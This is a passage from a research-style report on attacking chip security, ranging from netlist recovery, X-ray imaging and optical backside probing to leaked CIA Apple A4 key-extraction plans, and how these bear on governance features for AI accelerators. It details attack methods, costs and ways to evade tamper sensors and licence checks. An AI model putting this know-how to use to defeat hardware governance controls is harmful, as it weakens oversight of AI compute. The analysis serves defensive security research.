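Most published research concerns much older chips than that. Forty papers on recovering netlists from chips name their process nodes, which Karadağ and colleagues found were mostly between 180 and 28 nanometres, generations that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four of the papers deal with FinFET chips, which have fin-shaped transistors and came into use around 2012. None covers gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel and which entered production around 2022. Another 39 papers do not name a node.

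The difficulty of the work only partly explains this gap. Teardown firms photograph wires far finer than those of a 28-nanometre chip, though over tiny areas. The organisations with the best equipment also publish the least. Authors with defence funding or affiliations shared data or software in 10 per cent of their papers, those with industry affiliations in 7 per cent, and the rest in 19 per cent. Classified state work doesn't appear in the survey. The papers therefore show the minimum that well-equipped laboratories can do with recent chips.

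The survey's team reproduced results from only seven of 30 published sets of software and data. It spent at least six hours on each set before giving up. Of the 30 sets, 25 were still available. They included 20 tools, all of which ran, though 14 needed adjustments first. Only 18 papers had available material and results that the team could test. Most of the 11 failures among them happened because chip images, netlists or scoring programs were missing. That doesn't mean the original results were wrong, but outsiders cannot check them, and a government agency often has to take a contractor's claims on trust.

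Publishing pictures of commercial chips often raises intellectual property problems. Karadağ and colleagues propose that researchers instead manufacture open-source designs at factories that allow their process details to be published, then photograph the chips and release the pictures with the correct answers.

### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays pass through all the layers of a chip, so in principle a laboratory could photograph the whole circuit without stripping it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sought faster chip imaging through a programme called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). Its usually quoted target was a tool that could image every layer in one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. By the calculation above, a single-beam electron microscope would need about 270 days for the finest layer alone.

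Ordinary X-ray lenses cannot focus sharply enough to show such small features, so ptychography does without them. A narrow X-ray beam lights overlapping spots on the sample, one at a time, and a detector records the pattern of scattered rays from each. A computer then works out which image would produce all these patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2024) imaged a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to examine individual transistors (*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*). The Paul Scherrer Institute's previous record, set in 2017, was 15 nanometres. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the team found that a slight wobble in the beam was blurring long exposures. The team therefore took many short exposures at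 each spot, used software to sort them by the beam's position, and added up those that matched.

The new method was 170 times faster than earlier work and recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second. If each element is a cube with sides of 4 nanometres, a cubic micrometre contains 15.6 million of them and takes about 19 minutes to image. At that rate, one square millimetre of chip, a hundredth of RAVEN's area, would take about 35 years to image to a depth of one micrometre.

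Coarser images take much less time. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours at a British facility (*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, 2022). They recorded flat images at up to 273 square micrometres a second, or a square millimetre in about an hour, but a three-dimensional image needs many of these from different angles. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) attributes the method's difficulty with larger volumes to this need to scan both across the sample and around it.

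*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports a speedup of up to 9.57 times from a neural network that learns from the measurements and the physics of the beam, without labelled examples. But reaching RAVEN's target at a resolution of 4 nanometres would take a speedup of tens of thousands of times.

X-ray imaging is non-destructive only for the piece under the beam. For the 4-nanometre record, the team used an ion beam to cut out a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide. A variant called laminography tilts the chip, so the laboratory can leave it as a flat sheet. The Paul Scherrer Institute used this to image a 16-nanometre FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. More recently, *BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller in Hamburg after thinning the chip from the back. The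 computed image is made of cubes 8.8 nanometres wide.

All these results came from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. Research institutes run them, and outsiders have to arrange time to use them. A state could reserve time at its own facility, but a criminal would probably have to explain the sample to the staff.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been building an X-ray tool that fits in an ordinary laboratory and uses an electron microscope as its X-ray source. The microscope's beam hits a thin film of platinum on the back of the chip. X-rays from that tiny spot pass through the circuit and spread out on the way to a detector, so the image is larger than the circuit. Levine, Alpert and colleagues used an earlier version to image part of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting that part out (*A tabletop X-ray tomography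 instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, 2023).

In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) used a better detector to image about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a similar chip in just over ten hours. The old detector had taken about 240 hours. The resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, enough for the chip's 160-nanometre wires but far too coarse for a current accelerator. The team believes it could have got comparable images in under two hours.

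At ten hours for that volume, one square millimetre of the same circuit would take about three years. At two hours, it would take seven to eight months. The chip could not have worked afterwards, because the team had thinned it to six circuit layers. Fonseca and colleagues expect that synchrotrons will always be faster and sharper. They built their tool for factories that need to find a fault within about a day and can't wait for time at a synchrotron.

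### Making sense of the gates

A laboratory that has recovered a netlist still has to work out what the circuit does, because the netlist contains no names or comments and doesn't mark the boundaries between parts of the design. Karadağ and colleagues divide this analysis into four steps, from grouping the gates to interpreting the result.

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers treats each bit in much the same way, so software can look for gates with similar surroundings and group them into one unit. Control logic, which determines what the chip does next, looks less regular, but its next state depends on its current one, so its signals run in loops that software can search for.

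The analyst then compares each group with a library of known circuits. If a group looks like an adder, for example, a mathematical solver can prove that it gives the same output as an adder for every input. Some programs also search for the typical structure of encryption circuits. An attacker who wants a key, or a place to inject a fault, may need only that part of the netlist.

Methods for recovering the algorithm and understanding its purpose remain much less developed. The survey describes one team that combined manual tracing with automatic simulation to produce a Python program that behaves like the circuit. They worked on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit comes from a configuration file, so they did not have to deal with errors from delayering and photography. Karadağ and colleagues found only proposals that an expert work out the algorithm's purpose by hand.

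AI models now do some of the early steps. Researchers train neural networks on libraries of known circuits to label groups of gates, and a 2025 paper uses a relative of the language model BERT to work out which gates handle bits of the same number. But nearly all the published methods assume an error-free netlist, which a laboratory working from a physical chip never has. Some researchers test their programs on simplified circuits, and many of the programs need an expert to adjust them for each design. The survey found no system that does the whole analysis automatically.

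Work published up to December 2025, when the survey's search ended, therefore does not show that AI has greatly cut the labour of understanding a netlist. There is little public evidence from 2026 on what newer general-purpose models can do. A model that could reliably read a large netlist that contains errors would remove much of the expert work that now protects complex chips, but photographing the chip would take just as long.

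Any work that AI saved would be hard to measure without a baseline for unaided analysts. Fyrbiak and colleagues suggest studying analysts the way psychologists study chess masters, who recognise familiar patterns at a glance where a novice works through each move. A circuit that is a puzzle the first time becomes routine once the analyst has solved it. A laboratory that had already analysed one generation of an accelerator would have a head start on the next, with or without AI.

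## The Apple A4 and the documented work of state laboratories

The organisations most likely to have such a head start publish little. The main exception is a set of secret American documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists. In March 2015 the news site The Intercept (2015) used them to report that researchers working with the CIA had spent years trying to break the security of Apple's phones and tablets. One document outlines a plan to take apart Apple's A4 processor and recover a secret key from it.

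### A plan to take the A4 apart

The plan was the subject of a talk at the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a conference the CIA had held every year since 2006. According to *TCB Jamboree*, a leaked wiki page that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has put online, the conference brought together CIA analysts and their research contractors. Only US personnel could attend. The ACLU's *TCB Jamboree 2012 Invitation* gives the venue as a Lockheed Martin office in Virginia and asks for talks that would help developers "circumvent or exploit new security capabilities".

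Apple builds two keys into each processor. The user ID (UID) key is different in every device and protects the owner's data. The group ID (GID) key is the same in every device with the same processor, and it decrypts the startup firmware. Software can make the chip's encryption circuit use either key, but it cannot read the keys.

The 2011 talk was about the GID key. The Intercept published its abstract in 2015 as *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor*. At the time, American agencies could read Apple's startup code only if they found a software flaw that let them run their own code on a device. The presenters wrote that the agencies relied on very few such flaws and that Apple eventually fixed them. With the GID key, analysts could decrypt the startup code directly and search it for new flaws, which would then work on the iPhone 4, the iPod touch and the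 iPad. The key does not sign anything, so it would not have let them install their own firmware. The Intercept corrected an early version of its story on this point.

The presenters did not know where on the chip the key was. Apple and its suppliers did not disclose the design, so the secret American project relied partly on reverse-engineering reports of the kind that commercial teardown firms sell. Some of these reports had concluded that Samsung made the A4 and used its own layout for the processor core. If so, Samsung might also have supplied the memory that held the key. The presenters thought eFuses, tiny links that a manufacturer breaks with an electric current to record data, would be ideal for storing the key. They planned to compare the A4 with Samsung chips they knew, to work out what kind of memory it used and where that memory was.

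The presenters described eFuses as more tamper-resistant than other memory. But a blown eFuse leaves a permanently broken link, which a laboratory may be able to see after stripping the chip, much as IOActive saw the programmed antifuses in the RP2350.

Because every device shares the key, a laboratory can combine readings from several chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each reading gets one bit in a hundred wrong. The chance of reading a 256-bit key from one chip without any error is

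0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 8%

If the laboratory reads three chips and takes the majority value for each bit, the error rate falls to about 3 bits in 10,000 and the chance of a perfect key rises to 93 per cent, assuming the errors fall in different places on each chip. Combining chips does not help with a UID key, which exists in only one device. According to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), there was no public evidence that extracting a UID key from the silicon was economically feasible.

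The presenters promised to report their progress in locating the GID key and to discuss how to recover it, but they did not claim to have recovered it.

### Sandia's role and the press reports

The published copy of the abstract does not name the presenters or any laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, appears in two other documents, both about talks in 2012. The ACLU's *Apple A4/A5 Application Processors Analysis* lists Sandia as a presenter but has no abstract, only an instruction to contact an official for details. The Intercept's *Strawhorse* (2015) is about altering the software developers use to write Apple apps, not about opening chips.

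It is reasonable to guess that Sandia also did the work on physical extraction, since it spoke about the same processor a year later and designs and tests chips itself. But the conference was open to all the contractors in the CIA's programme, so another contractor could have done it.

The Intercept attributed the Apple research in general to Sandia and noted that the documents do not address how successful it was. Some other accounts were less careful. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote that the report suggested Sandia had extracted a secret key. The International Business Times headline *CIA hacked iPhone, iPad and Mac security* claimed success. Common Dreams (2015) reported that Sandia had hosted the conference and that Lockheed Martin owned Sandia, though the government owned the laboratories and a Lockheed subsidiary ran them. CIO's *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat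 Apple device security* distinguished the two A4 talks of 2011 from Sandia's and said it was unclear whether the researchers ever recovered the key.

Some sceptics also overstated their case. Tripwire's *The CIA Spy Campaign Against Apple* objected that the document linked from the story did not support its claims or even mention Apple. This is true of the conference invitation, but the abstracts name Apple's processors and the key.

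### Whether anyone recovered the key

A talk at the same conference covered getting the GID key without opening the chip. The ACLU's *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* describes measuring the electromagnetic signals the chip gives off while it encrypts data. An analyst collects many measurements and checks which guess at part of the key best explains the variations. These presenters also promised only a progress report.

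Ten years later, academics showed that this approach works. Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues extracted the UID key from an iPhone 4, which contains the A4, in three weeks (*Let's Take it Offline*, 2021). They used a publicly known flaw in the boot ROM to run their own code, made the encryption circuit process data of their choice, and recorded its emissions. They needed 200 million recordings, according to *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021). The procedure for the GID key is identical, and the team thinks the CIA's researchers probably used a very similar one.

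Anyone with the UID key can guess the owner's passcode on fast computers instead of on the phone. The phone takes about 80 milliseconds for each guess, so trying every eight-digit code on it would take

10⁸ × 0.08 seconds ≈ 92 days

The search took less than three hours on two graphics cards. In *Hardwear.io Netherlands 2022 Links*, tihmstar (2022), who describes hacking Apple devices as his hobby, announced a talk on extracting both keys from electromagnetic emissions. He said the same search took 27 minutes on one card.

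If the CIA's researchers succeeded with electromagnetic measurements, they no longer needed to take the A4 apart. The physical method would still have been worth developing, because the measurements require running code on the phone, which takes the kind of software flaw that the agencies were short of. A laboratory that could read the key from the silicon could decrypt the firmware for a new processor before anyone had found a flaw in it.

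Sandia's 2012 talk covered the A4 again, along with its successor, the A5. The researchers may still have been stuck on the older chip, or they may have been applying a method that had worked on it to the A5. The ten years between the CIA talk and the academic attack do not show how far ahead the state was, because nobody outside knows whether its researchers succeeded.

### Security chips from five manufacturers

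A talk at the 2010 conference made firmer claims. The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) dates it to 16 March, six weeks after Christopher Tarnovsky described how he had opened an Infineon security chip. The presenters wrote that they had used publicly known attacks against TPMs from five manufacturers, measuring the chips' power consumption to extract private keys. They also promised results from measuring a TPM's electromagnetic signals while the chip was still on the motherboard.

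They added that they had "an entirely new unpublished attack" that recovered a key from a single recording. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 200 million recordings for the iPhone 4, because the two attacks targeted different kinds of encryption. The new attack also worked only against a particular way of computing RSA signatures and decryptions.

The Intercept reported that the researchers could extract the keys used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption. In *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) found the source document much less definite and thought that the leaked documents contained little hard information. He noted that power analysis works only while the chip is running and holds the key. He concluded that the NSA could probably attack a running computer in clever ways, but not simply take an encrypted drive and recover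 its key.

None of the methods in that abstract involves opening the TPM. The strongest claims in the conference documents are therefore about non-invasive attacks, and the only evidence for invasive ones is a plan and a progress report.

### East Germany's copy of a DEC processor

The evidence from East Germany is firmer because the country manufactured the chips it copied. Western embargoes restricted its access to advanced computers, so the state bought Western equipment illegally, reverse engineered it and sold the resulting machines to its allies. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt*, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, received a U80701 processor on 14 August 1989. Engineers had developed it by reverse engineering the MicroVAX 78032, a processor made by the American company DEC. Bitsavers' *MicroVAX II (1985)* dates the original to 1985, so the copy appeared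 about four years later. Wikiwand's *MicroVAX 78032* mentions a separate Soviet clone.

The engineers could have traced this circuit with ordinary optical microscopes. DEC made the companion arithmetic chip on a 3-micrometre process with two metal layers, and visible light can separate lines several times closer together than that. But manufacturing a copy requires recovering the entire circuit without errors and adapting it to another factory's process. The reverse engineering probably took less than the four years, because some of that time must have been spent on manufacturing and the engineers may not have started as soon as the original appeared.

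The government gave microelectronics high priority from the late 1970s and spent enormous sums trying to catch up with the West. The CPU Shack's *East German CPU's* lists three state institutions that made chips, in Frankfurt (Oder), Erfurt and Dresden. The money paid for factories and machinery as well as reverse engineering, so it is hard to say what copying this one processor cost. The spending does show that a state may copy a chip it cannot buy even when no company could profit from it.

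### How the US government tested the Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government wanted the public to use an encryption chip that even foreign states could not reverse engineer. The chip, called Clipper, would encrypt telephone calls but let law enforcement listen with legal authorisation. Each chip sent an access field with the call, which contained the key to that call, encrypted with a key unique to the chip. Two independent agents each held half of the unique key.

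The Clipper scheme, an early governance feature, depended on keeping the chip's encryption algorithm, SKIPJACK, secret. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) explains that anyone who knew the algorithm could build a device that worked with Clipper telephones but did not provide a proper access field.

An official description, in a copy kept by Idaho State University, calls the chip resistant to reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary". The government invited five outside experts, including Brickell and Denning, to check the algorithm, and they decided to examine the rest of the system too. They could estimate the algorithm's strength from the length of its keys, which were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before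 trying every SKIPJACK key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

The group had no comparable figure for the chip. NSA staff briefed its members on how the chip resisted reverse engineering, and one of the five, Walter Tuchman, investigated this. The interim report of July 1993 does not give his findings, because the group left the rest of the system to a final report.

Outsiders could only guess how the Clipper chip was protected. Tim May, a former Intel engineer, suggested on a mailing list that the designers might have hidden key circuits under other layers and stored data in memory cells too small to probe easily. He thought the easiest way to get the details was probably to pay someone for them. In 2009 Travis Goodspeed opened a Clipper chip and published a photograph of the die, which Crypto Museum reproduces. The photograph shows that the package was easy to open, but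 not how hard it would have been to recover the algorithm or a key. An easier attack, which did not require opening the chip, had been public since 1994, when Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could get round the access field by trying false fields until one passed a 16-bit check.

### Phones that the police could not open

The police do not seem to benefit much from whatever the intelligence agencies can do. In February 2016 the FBI announced that it could not unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c. Skorobogatov and Kuhn, in *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, then described a way around the limit of ten passcode guesses. The attacker copies the phone's flash memory and restores the copy after a few wrong guesses, which erases the record of those guesses. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* describes the attack as inexpensive. In 2018 the American company Grayshift began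 selling GrayKey, a device that was said to unlock iPhones by guessing the passcode. Neither method requires opening the processor.

Five years before the FBI's announcement, CIA contractors were discussing how to extract an Apple key from silicon. They wanted the shared key, but the FBI would have needed the UID key from the one phone it had, or a way to keep guessing the passcode. Perhaps no American laboratory could do it. An intelligence agency might also have refused to help, since using a secret method in a criminal case risks exposing it in court.

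Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the Bochum study of hardware Trojans, which did not involve extracting evidence from a suspect's phone.

### What states have that others lack

The best-documented advantage of a state laboratory is its permanent staff. In 2012, a US intelligence project to defeat commercial security products had $35 million and more than 200 people, according to The Intercept's report on the secret 2013 intelligence budget. The project was supposed to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. If one year's budget covered all 50, each would cost about $700,000, which is within the budget RAND assumes for its middle level of attacker. A rich criminal group might therefore be able to afford one such attack, but not 50 at a time. The project also worked on software and network protocols, and the reported figures do not show how much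 was spent on chips.

The evidence for unpublished methods is much weaker. It rests mainly on the 2010 claim of a new attack on TPMs, and outsiders cannot check whether that attack was new. Anyone can buy consumer products such as phones, so a state's money helps it obtain samples only when they are expensive.

State laboratories' access to design files is mostly an assumption. The A4 researchers evidently did not have Apple's, since they had to work out who had made the chip and where the key might be. But states can steal secrets from manufacturers. The Intercept reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole large quantities of encryption keys. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) also reports that many of the NSA's most closely guarded secrets concern its relationships with companies. An agency that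 can get a key from the manufacturer does not need to extract it from the chip, so the absence of a documented extraction is only weak evidence that state laboratories cannot do one.

Secrecy keeps manufacturers from fixing the weaknesses a state exploits. Apple could read about the A4 talks only four years after they took place, whereas Raspberry Pi required contestants to disclose their attacks and then repaired most of the weaknesses. Secrecy also hides failures. Most of what Snowden's documents reveal about chips is a list of talks, some of which may describe ambitious projects that came to nothing.

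The documents are also old, and none describes work on a chip newer than the A5 of 2011. The intelligence agencies later funded RAVEN, a programme for faster chip imaging, which suggests they did not already have such a tool, though they may have wanted an unclassified version for wider use.

Much less is known about China and Russia. Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU told The Intercept that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could quite likely find the same flaws in Apple's products as American ones. That was an expert's guess about security flaws in general, not about opening chips. The Soviet copy of the MicroVAX shows that the Soviet Union could reverse engineer a processor in the 1980s, and Chinese companies sell circuit analysis today, but neither fact shows what the two governments' own laboratories can do with a recent chip. The American record is the fullest because no leak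 comparable to Snowden's has described those laboratories, so it doesn't show that American laboratories are the most capable.

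## Probing through the back of the chip, from 28 nanometres to the leading edge

The leaked documents on American state laboratories end with a chip from 2011. Since then, university teams have published attacks using instruments that chipmakers built to find faults in their own products. The best documented technique is optical probing, which reads a running chip with infrared light sent through the back of the die. Because the light enters from the back, it avoids the mesh that Tarnovsky had to get past with an ion beam.

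Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues tried this on a common 28-nanometre FPGA in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017). Companies encrypt an FPGA's configuration file so that competitors cannot copy their designs, and the chip decrypts the file at startup with a key stored on the die. The team knew nothing about the decryption hardware beforehand, but found the relevant circuits and read the decrypted file inside the chip. They did not recover the key, but an attacker who can read the decrypted file doesn't need the key to get the design.

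### How light shows what a transistor is doing

Silicon lets infrared light through at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres, so a microscope can focus an infrared laser on the transistors through the back of the chip. Some of the light reflects back. The voltage in a transistor slightly changes how the silicon around it absorbs and bends light, so the reflection varies with the signal.

If the laser stays on one spot, a detector can record the signal there over time. If the laser scans an area and the detector keeps only variations at one chosen frequency, the result is a map of the circuits switching at that frequency. An attacker uses the map to find a circuit, then holds the laser on it to read the data. The variation is so weak that the attacker has to average many repetitions of the same signal. This was possible in 2017 because an FPGA decrypts the same file every time it starts.

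Tajik and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days to do the optical work and reverse engineer the security hardware. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2021) put the time for recording the raw decrypted data at 43 minutes. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues report in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) that failure-analysis laboratories rent out a suitable microscope with an operator for about $300 an hour. At that rate, ten eight-hour days would cost $24,000 and 43 minutes about $215. The first figure is too high if much of the time was spent on analysis away from the microscope, and neither includes the attacker's own labour.

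The attack needed no circuit edit because it used light instead of a needle, which requires a metal contact. It also needed none of the usual preparation of the die. Manufacturers mount many modern chips face down, in a flip-chip package, so the back of the silicon is already exposed or sits just under a lid. For this reason, *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), which deals with circuits that work only after receiving a secret key, rates optical probing a more serious threat than ion beams or needles.

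*Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, from 2018, describes a different optical method for reading a stored key. A laser gently warmed one memory cell after another, revealing a 256-bit key in a 20-nanometre FPGA. The main power was off, and only the battery that preserves the key was connected. The researchers developed the attack in less than seven hours. They also built a prototype countermeasure and report that it worked.

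### Snapshots that defeat masking

Averaging fails if the data changes on every run. Many security chips, including those in bank cards, therefore use masking. They split each secret bit into random shares, as in t-private circuits, and draw new shares for each run. An attacker with conventional equipment has to combine noisy measurements of every share, and the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of shares.

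Krachenfels and colleagues got around this by stopping the chip's clock, so that the registers held their contents, and varying the supply voltage slightly. The varying voltage made the light reflected from switched-on transistors vary too, while the others gave almost no signal. One scan could therefore show the state of every register in view, without repeating the calculation. Failure analysts had already developed the technique, and the team's contribution was to use it as an attack.

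The target was a 60-nanometre FPGA running masked encryption. If the attacker knows where the registers are, a version with three shares takes 65 minutes and costs about $325 in microscope time. Five shares take 108 minutes and cost $540. The time for n shares is roughly

T(n) ≈ 22 minutes × n

so a designer who doubles the number of shares only doubles the attacker's bill. Without a map of the registers, an attack on the two-share version took 24 hours of scanning, or $7,200. A needle station would be much less suitable, since the most advanced commercial one in 2020 had eight needles.

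The method's weak point is that the attacker usually has to stop the chip's clock. This is easy when the clock signal comes from outside the chip, but many secure chips generate their own. In 2020, Krachenfels and colleagues thought the most realistic way to stop an internal clock was to cut its wires with an ion beam, a circuit edit that optical probing otherwise avoids. They also noted that the attacker does not have to stop the clock on chips that leave secrets in their registers after finishing a calculation.

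### Detectors and their limits

Ordinary light sensors do not respond to the infrared laser, because its light has too little energy to free electrons in silicon. Krachenfels and colleagues suggested sensors that detect the heat the laser produces. These would have to work independently of the chip's main clock, because an attacker could otherwise disable them by stopping the clock. The researchers also suggested on-die voltage regulators to keep an attacker from varying the supply voltage. A passive coating on the back would not help, since an attacker can polish it off, but an active coating that interacts with the transistors could detect its own removal.

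*LaserEscape* (Monfared, Mitard and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody had manufactured and tested the earlier defences against optical probing. Most required changes to the standard cells from which designers build chips. One detector did work on FPGAs, but it was so sensitive to its surroundings that it raised many false alarms.

Their own design places small timing circuits beside the sensitive logic. A laser warms the circuits it hits and slows them slightly, which sets off an alarm. The FPGA then moves the registers that hold the key out of the laser's field of view or changes what the threatened gates compute. The team attacked protected and unprotected designs on a 28-nanometre chip and reports reliable detection without interrupting the chip's work. A false alarm would therefore do much less harm than one that erases the keys. But this response relies on an FPGA's ability to rewire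 itself. Chips without that ability, including AI accelerators, would need spare copies of the circuit and switches to choose between them.

A year later, some of the same researchers recovered secret bits from 28-nanometre AMD FPGAs despite clock and voltage sensors meant to detect tampering (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, *Chypnosis*, 2025). They warn that possible remedies often require changes outside the chip or don't work with existing hardware.

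Two groups found a further weakness in a reliability feature of AMD's 7-series FPGAs. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in the configuration memory, so the chip can periodically read back the whole configuration and check it for errors. The check uses the decrypted data. In *Leakback CRC* (2026), Seifert, Paar and colleagues observed this data with optical probing and reconstructed the design's complete netlist. They could not recover data that changes while the design runs, because the check leaves it out. AMD's February 2026 security bulletin, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, credits a different group with reporting a similar problem.

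This netlist describes the design loaded into the FPGA, not the silicon itself. Nobody has obtained an ordinary chip's netlist this way, because its circuit is fixed in the layout and never travels over a bus.

In September, AMD published a second bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), about FPGAs that decrypt parts of their own configuration while running. AMD regards both attacks as outside the threat model for these chips. It advises customers to keep the devices physically secure and to consider enclosures that respond to tampering. That advice is reasonable for a company guarding its own equipment, but it doesn't help against an attacker who owns the chip.

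Nine years of published work gives strong evidence about 28-nanometre FPGAs but much less about newer chips. Researchers favour FPGAs because they can buy them easily and load their own test circuits. Nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on AI chips, so O'Gara and colleagues recommend testing on FPGAs instead if the AI chips' designers won't cooperate.

### Finer wires and more layers

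Light from the back never passes through the wiring, so extra metal layers hardly affect optical probing. The size of the circuits matters more. The resolution formula for visible-light microscopes also applies here, and infrared's longer wavelength makes the resolution worse. Infrared light and an ordinary lens can resolve details of about 1 micrometre. A solid immersion lens, which touches the back of the chip so that the light does not cross an air gap, improves this to about 200 nanometres.

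On Huawei's Kirin 9030, the storage circuit that Ahmad and Wagner use in their density calculation measures about 1.08 by 0.23 micrometres. A spot 1 micrometre square would cover about four of these circuits and mix their signals. A 200-nanometre spot would be roughly as wide as the circuit's shorter side, so an attacker might still tell one circuit from the next.

But some parts of a chip do not shrink with its process. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that a key-memory cell on a 20-nanometre FPGA measures about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, some 35 times the area of the storage circuit on the Kirin. The cell is large to limit leakage current, because the memory has to run on a battery for years.

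Ion-beam edits become harder because, from the front, the operator has to drill through more layers between wires that are closer together. The finest wires on the Kirin are about 16 nanometres wide, with similar gaps between them, so the 10-nanometre precision that Skorobogatov gave in 2011 would leave almost no margin. An attacker can look for a place where the same signal runs through a wider wire higher up, but a careful designer would keep sensitive signals in the lower layers. The 22-nanometre chips that Infineon's hacking group spoke of editing in 2013 are several process generations behind the Kirin.

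Needles cannot land directly on wires this fine while the upper layers are in place. The attacker must either build contacts with an ion beam first or strip the chip and probe individual transistors. Probing a stripped chip shows how its transistors behave, but not what the chip was doing while it ran.

Each additional layer is another chance to ruin the sample during delayering. In the earlier example, a laboratory had a 25 per cent chance of capturing all 13 layers from a single copy. With 18 layers, the chance falls to 15 per cent. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues say that the growing number of layers has made it more attractive to start from the back, where the laboratory reaches the transistors and the finest wires first. To photograph the transistors from that side, a mill has to thin the silicon to between 0.5 and 1.5 micrometres, which is less than the unevenness they measured across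 their Intel processor.

### FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors

Current flows through thin ridges of silicon in a FinFET and through thin sheets in a gate-all-around transistor. Both shapes leave less silicon for the light to interact with, so the reflection should be weaker.

FinFETs have not prevented optical probing. Krachenfels and colleagues cite failure-analysis work that used it on 10-nanometre chips with a solid immersion lens, and all the 10-nanometre processes that reached production use FinFETs. Gate-all-around transistors may weaken the signal further, but there is no obvious reason for it to disappear. The attacker needs to detect a difference between a stored one and a stored zero, and may not have to resolve individual transistors to do so. In the 60-nanometre experiment, the area that yielded one register bit measured about 7 by 9 micrometres and contained several transistors.

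The shape of the transistors should matter less to someone cutting or touching wires, but an operator coming from the back has to pass between the transistors, and tighter layouts leave less room. Delayering chips with the new transistor shapes involves photographing finer details and removing more materials evenly, and published academic work on this still mostly concerns older processes.

### Power wiring on the back of the die

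Until recently, power and signal wires shared the front of the chip. Intel's 18A process moves the power wiring to the back. Intel attaches a second piece of silicon to the front for support, removes nearly all the silicon behind the transistors, and builds metal power lines there. The transistors then sit between two sets of metal wiring.

This is probably the worst of the changes discussed here for optical probing, because metal blocks infrared light. An attacker cannot strip all the power lines, since the chip needs them to run. They might probe through gaps between the lines, or use an ion beam to open a small window and rely on neighbouring lines to carry the current. Either would turn a technique that needed no preparation into a delicate invasive operation on a working chip.

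An operator planning a circuit edit would also lose the easier route through the back, which the power lines now obstruct. Going in from the front would mean cutting through the supporting silicon and then every signal layer. Power lines are wide compared with signal wires, so drilling between them may be feasible, but cutting too much metal could leave part of the chip without enough current.

Power wiring on the back would protect a chip much less if the attacker is willing to destroy it. A laboratory can remove the support from the front and strip the signal layers as before. IOActive read the RP2350's antifuses with the wiring removed and the power off, so metal behind the transistors probably would not have stopped it.

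The power wiring also blocks the view of Intel's engineers when they look for faults. They can plan for this by building test circuits into the chip or leaving gaps in the wiring where they expect to need a view. Either could also help an attacker, much as smartcard pirates once reconnected test circuits that manufacturers had disabled. Most AI accelerators in use in 2026 have FinFETs and conventional power wiring, so they do not yet have this protection.

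### Several dies in one package

Accelerators usually have one or more processor dies beside stacks of memory, all mounted on a thin base that connects them. The processor dies sit face down, with their backs towards the cooler, so once the cooler and any lid are off, light can reach them much as it would reach a single chip. Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) have begun to study systems made of separate dies, called chiplets, in *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*.

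The circuits that send signals between dies may be easier to probe than those within a die, because they drive longer connections and are usually larger. A secret that crosses between dies unencrypted would be exposed at both ends. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) says that most proposals for securing such packages put authentication and security management in one central chiplet, which could also show an attacker which chiplet to target. The paper lists ion-beam milling and optical probing among the threats to the contents of logic and memory.

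Stacked dies offer more protection. The upper die's wiring blocks the view of the lower one, and an attacker cannot remove the upper die if the chip has to keep running. A designer could therefore place the circuits for a governance feature in the lower die. Stacking helps less against delayering, because the attacker can grind away one die to reach the other, though photographing both requires additional copies of the chip.

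Cooling is a separate difficulty, because the cooler covers the surface the attacker wants to see. But a chip needs much less cooling while it checks its firmware or licence, because it has not yet started heavy work. An attacker could run the chip at low power to observe the check.

### Very large dies

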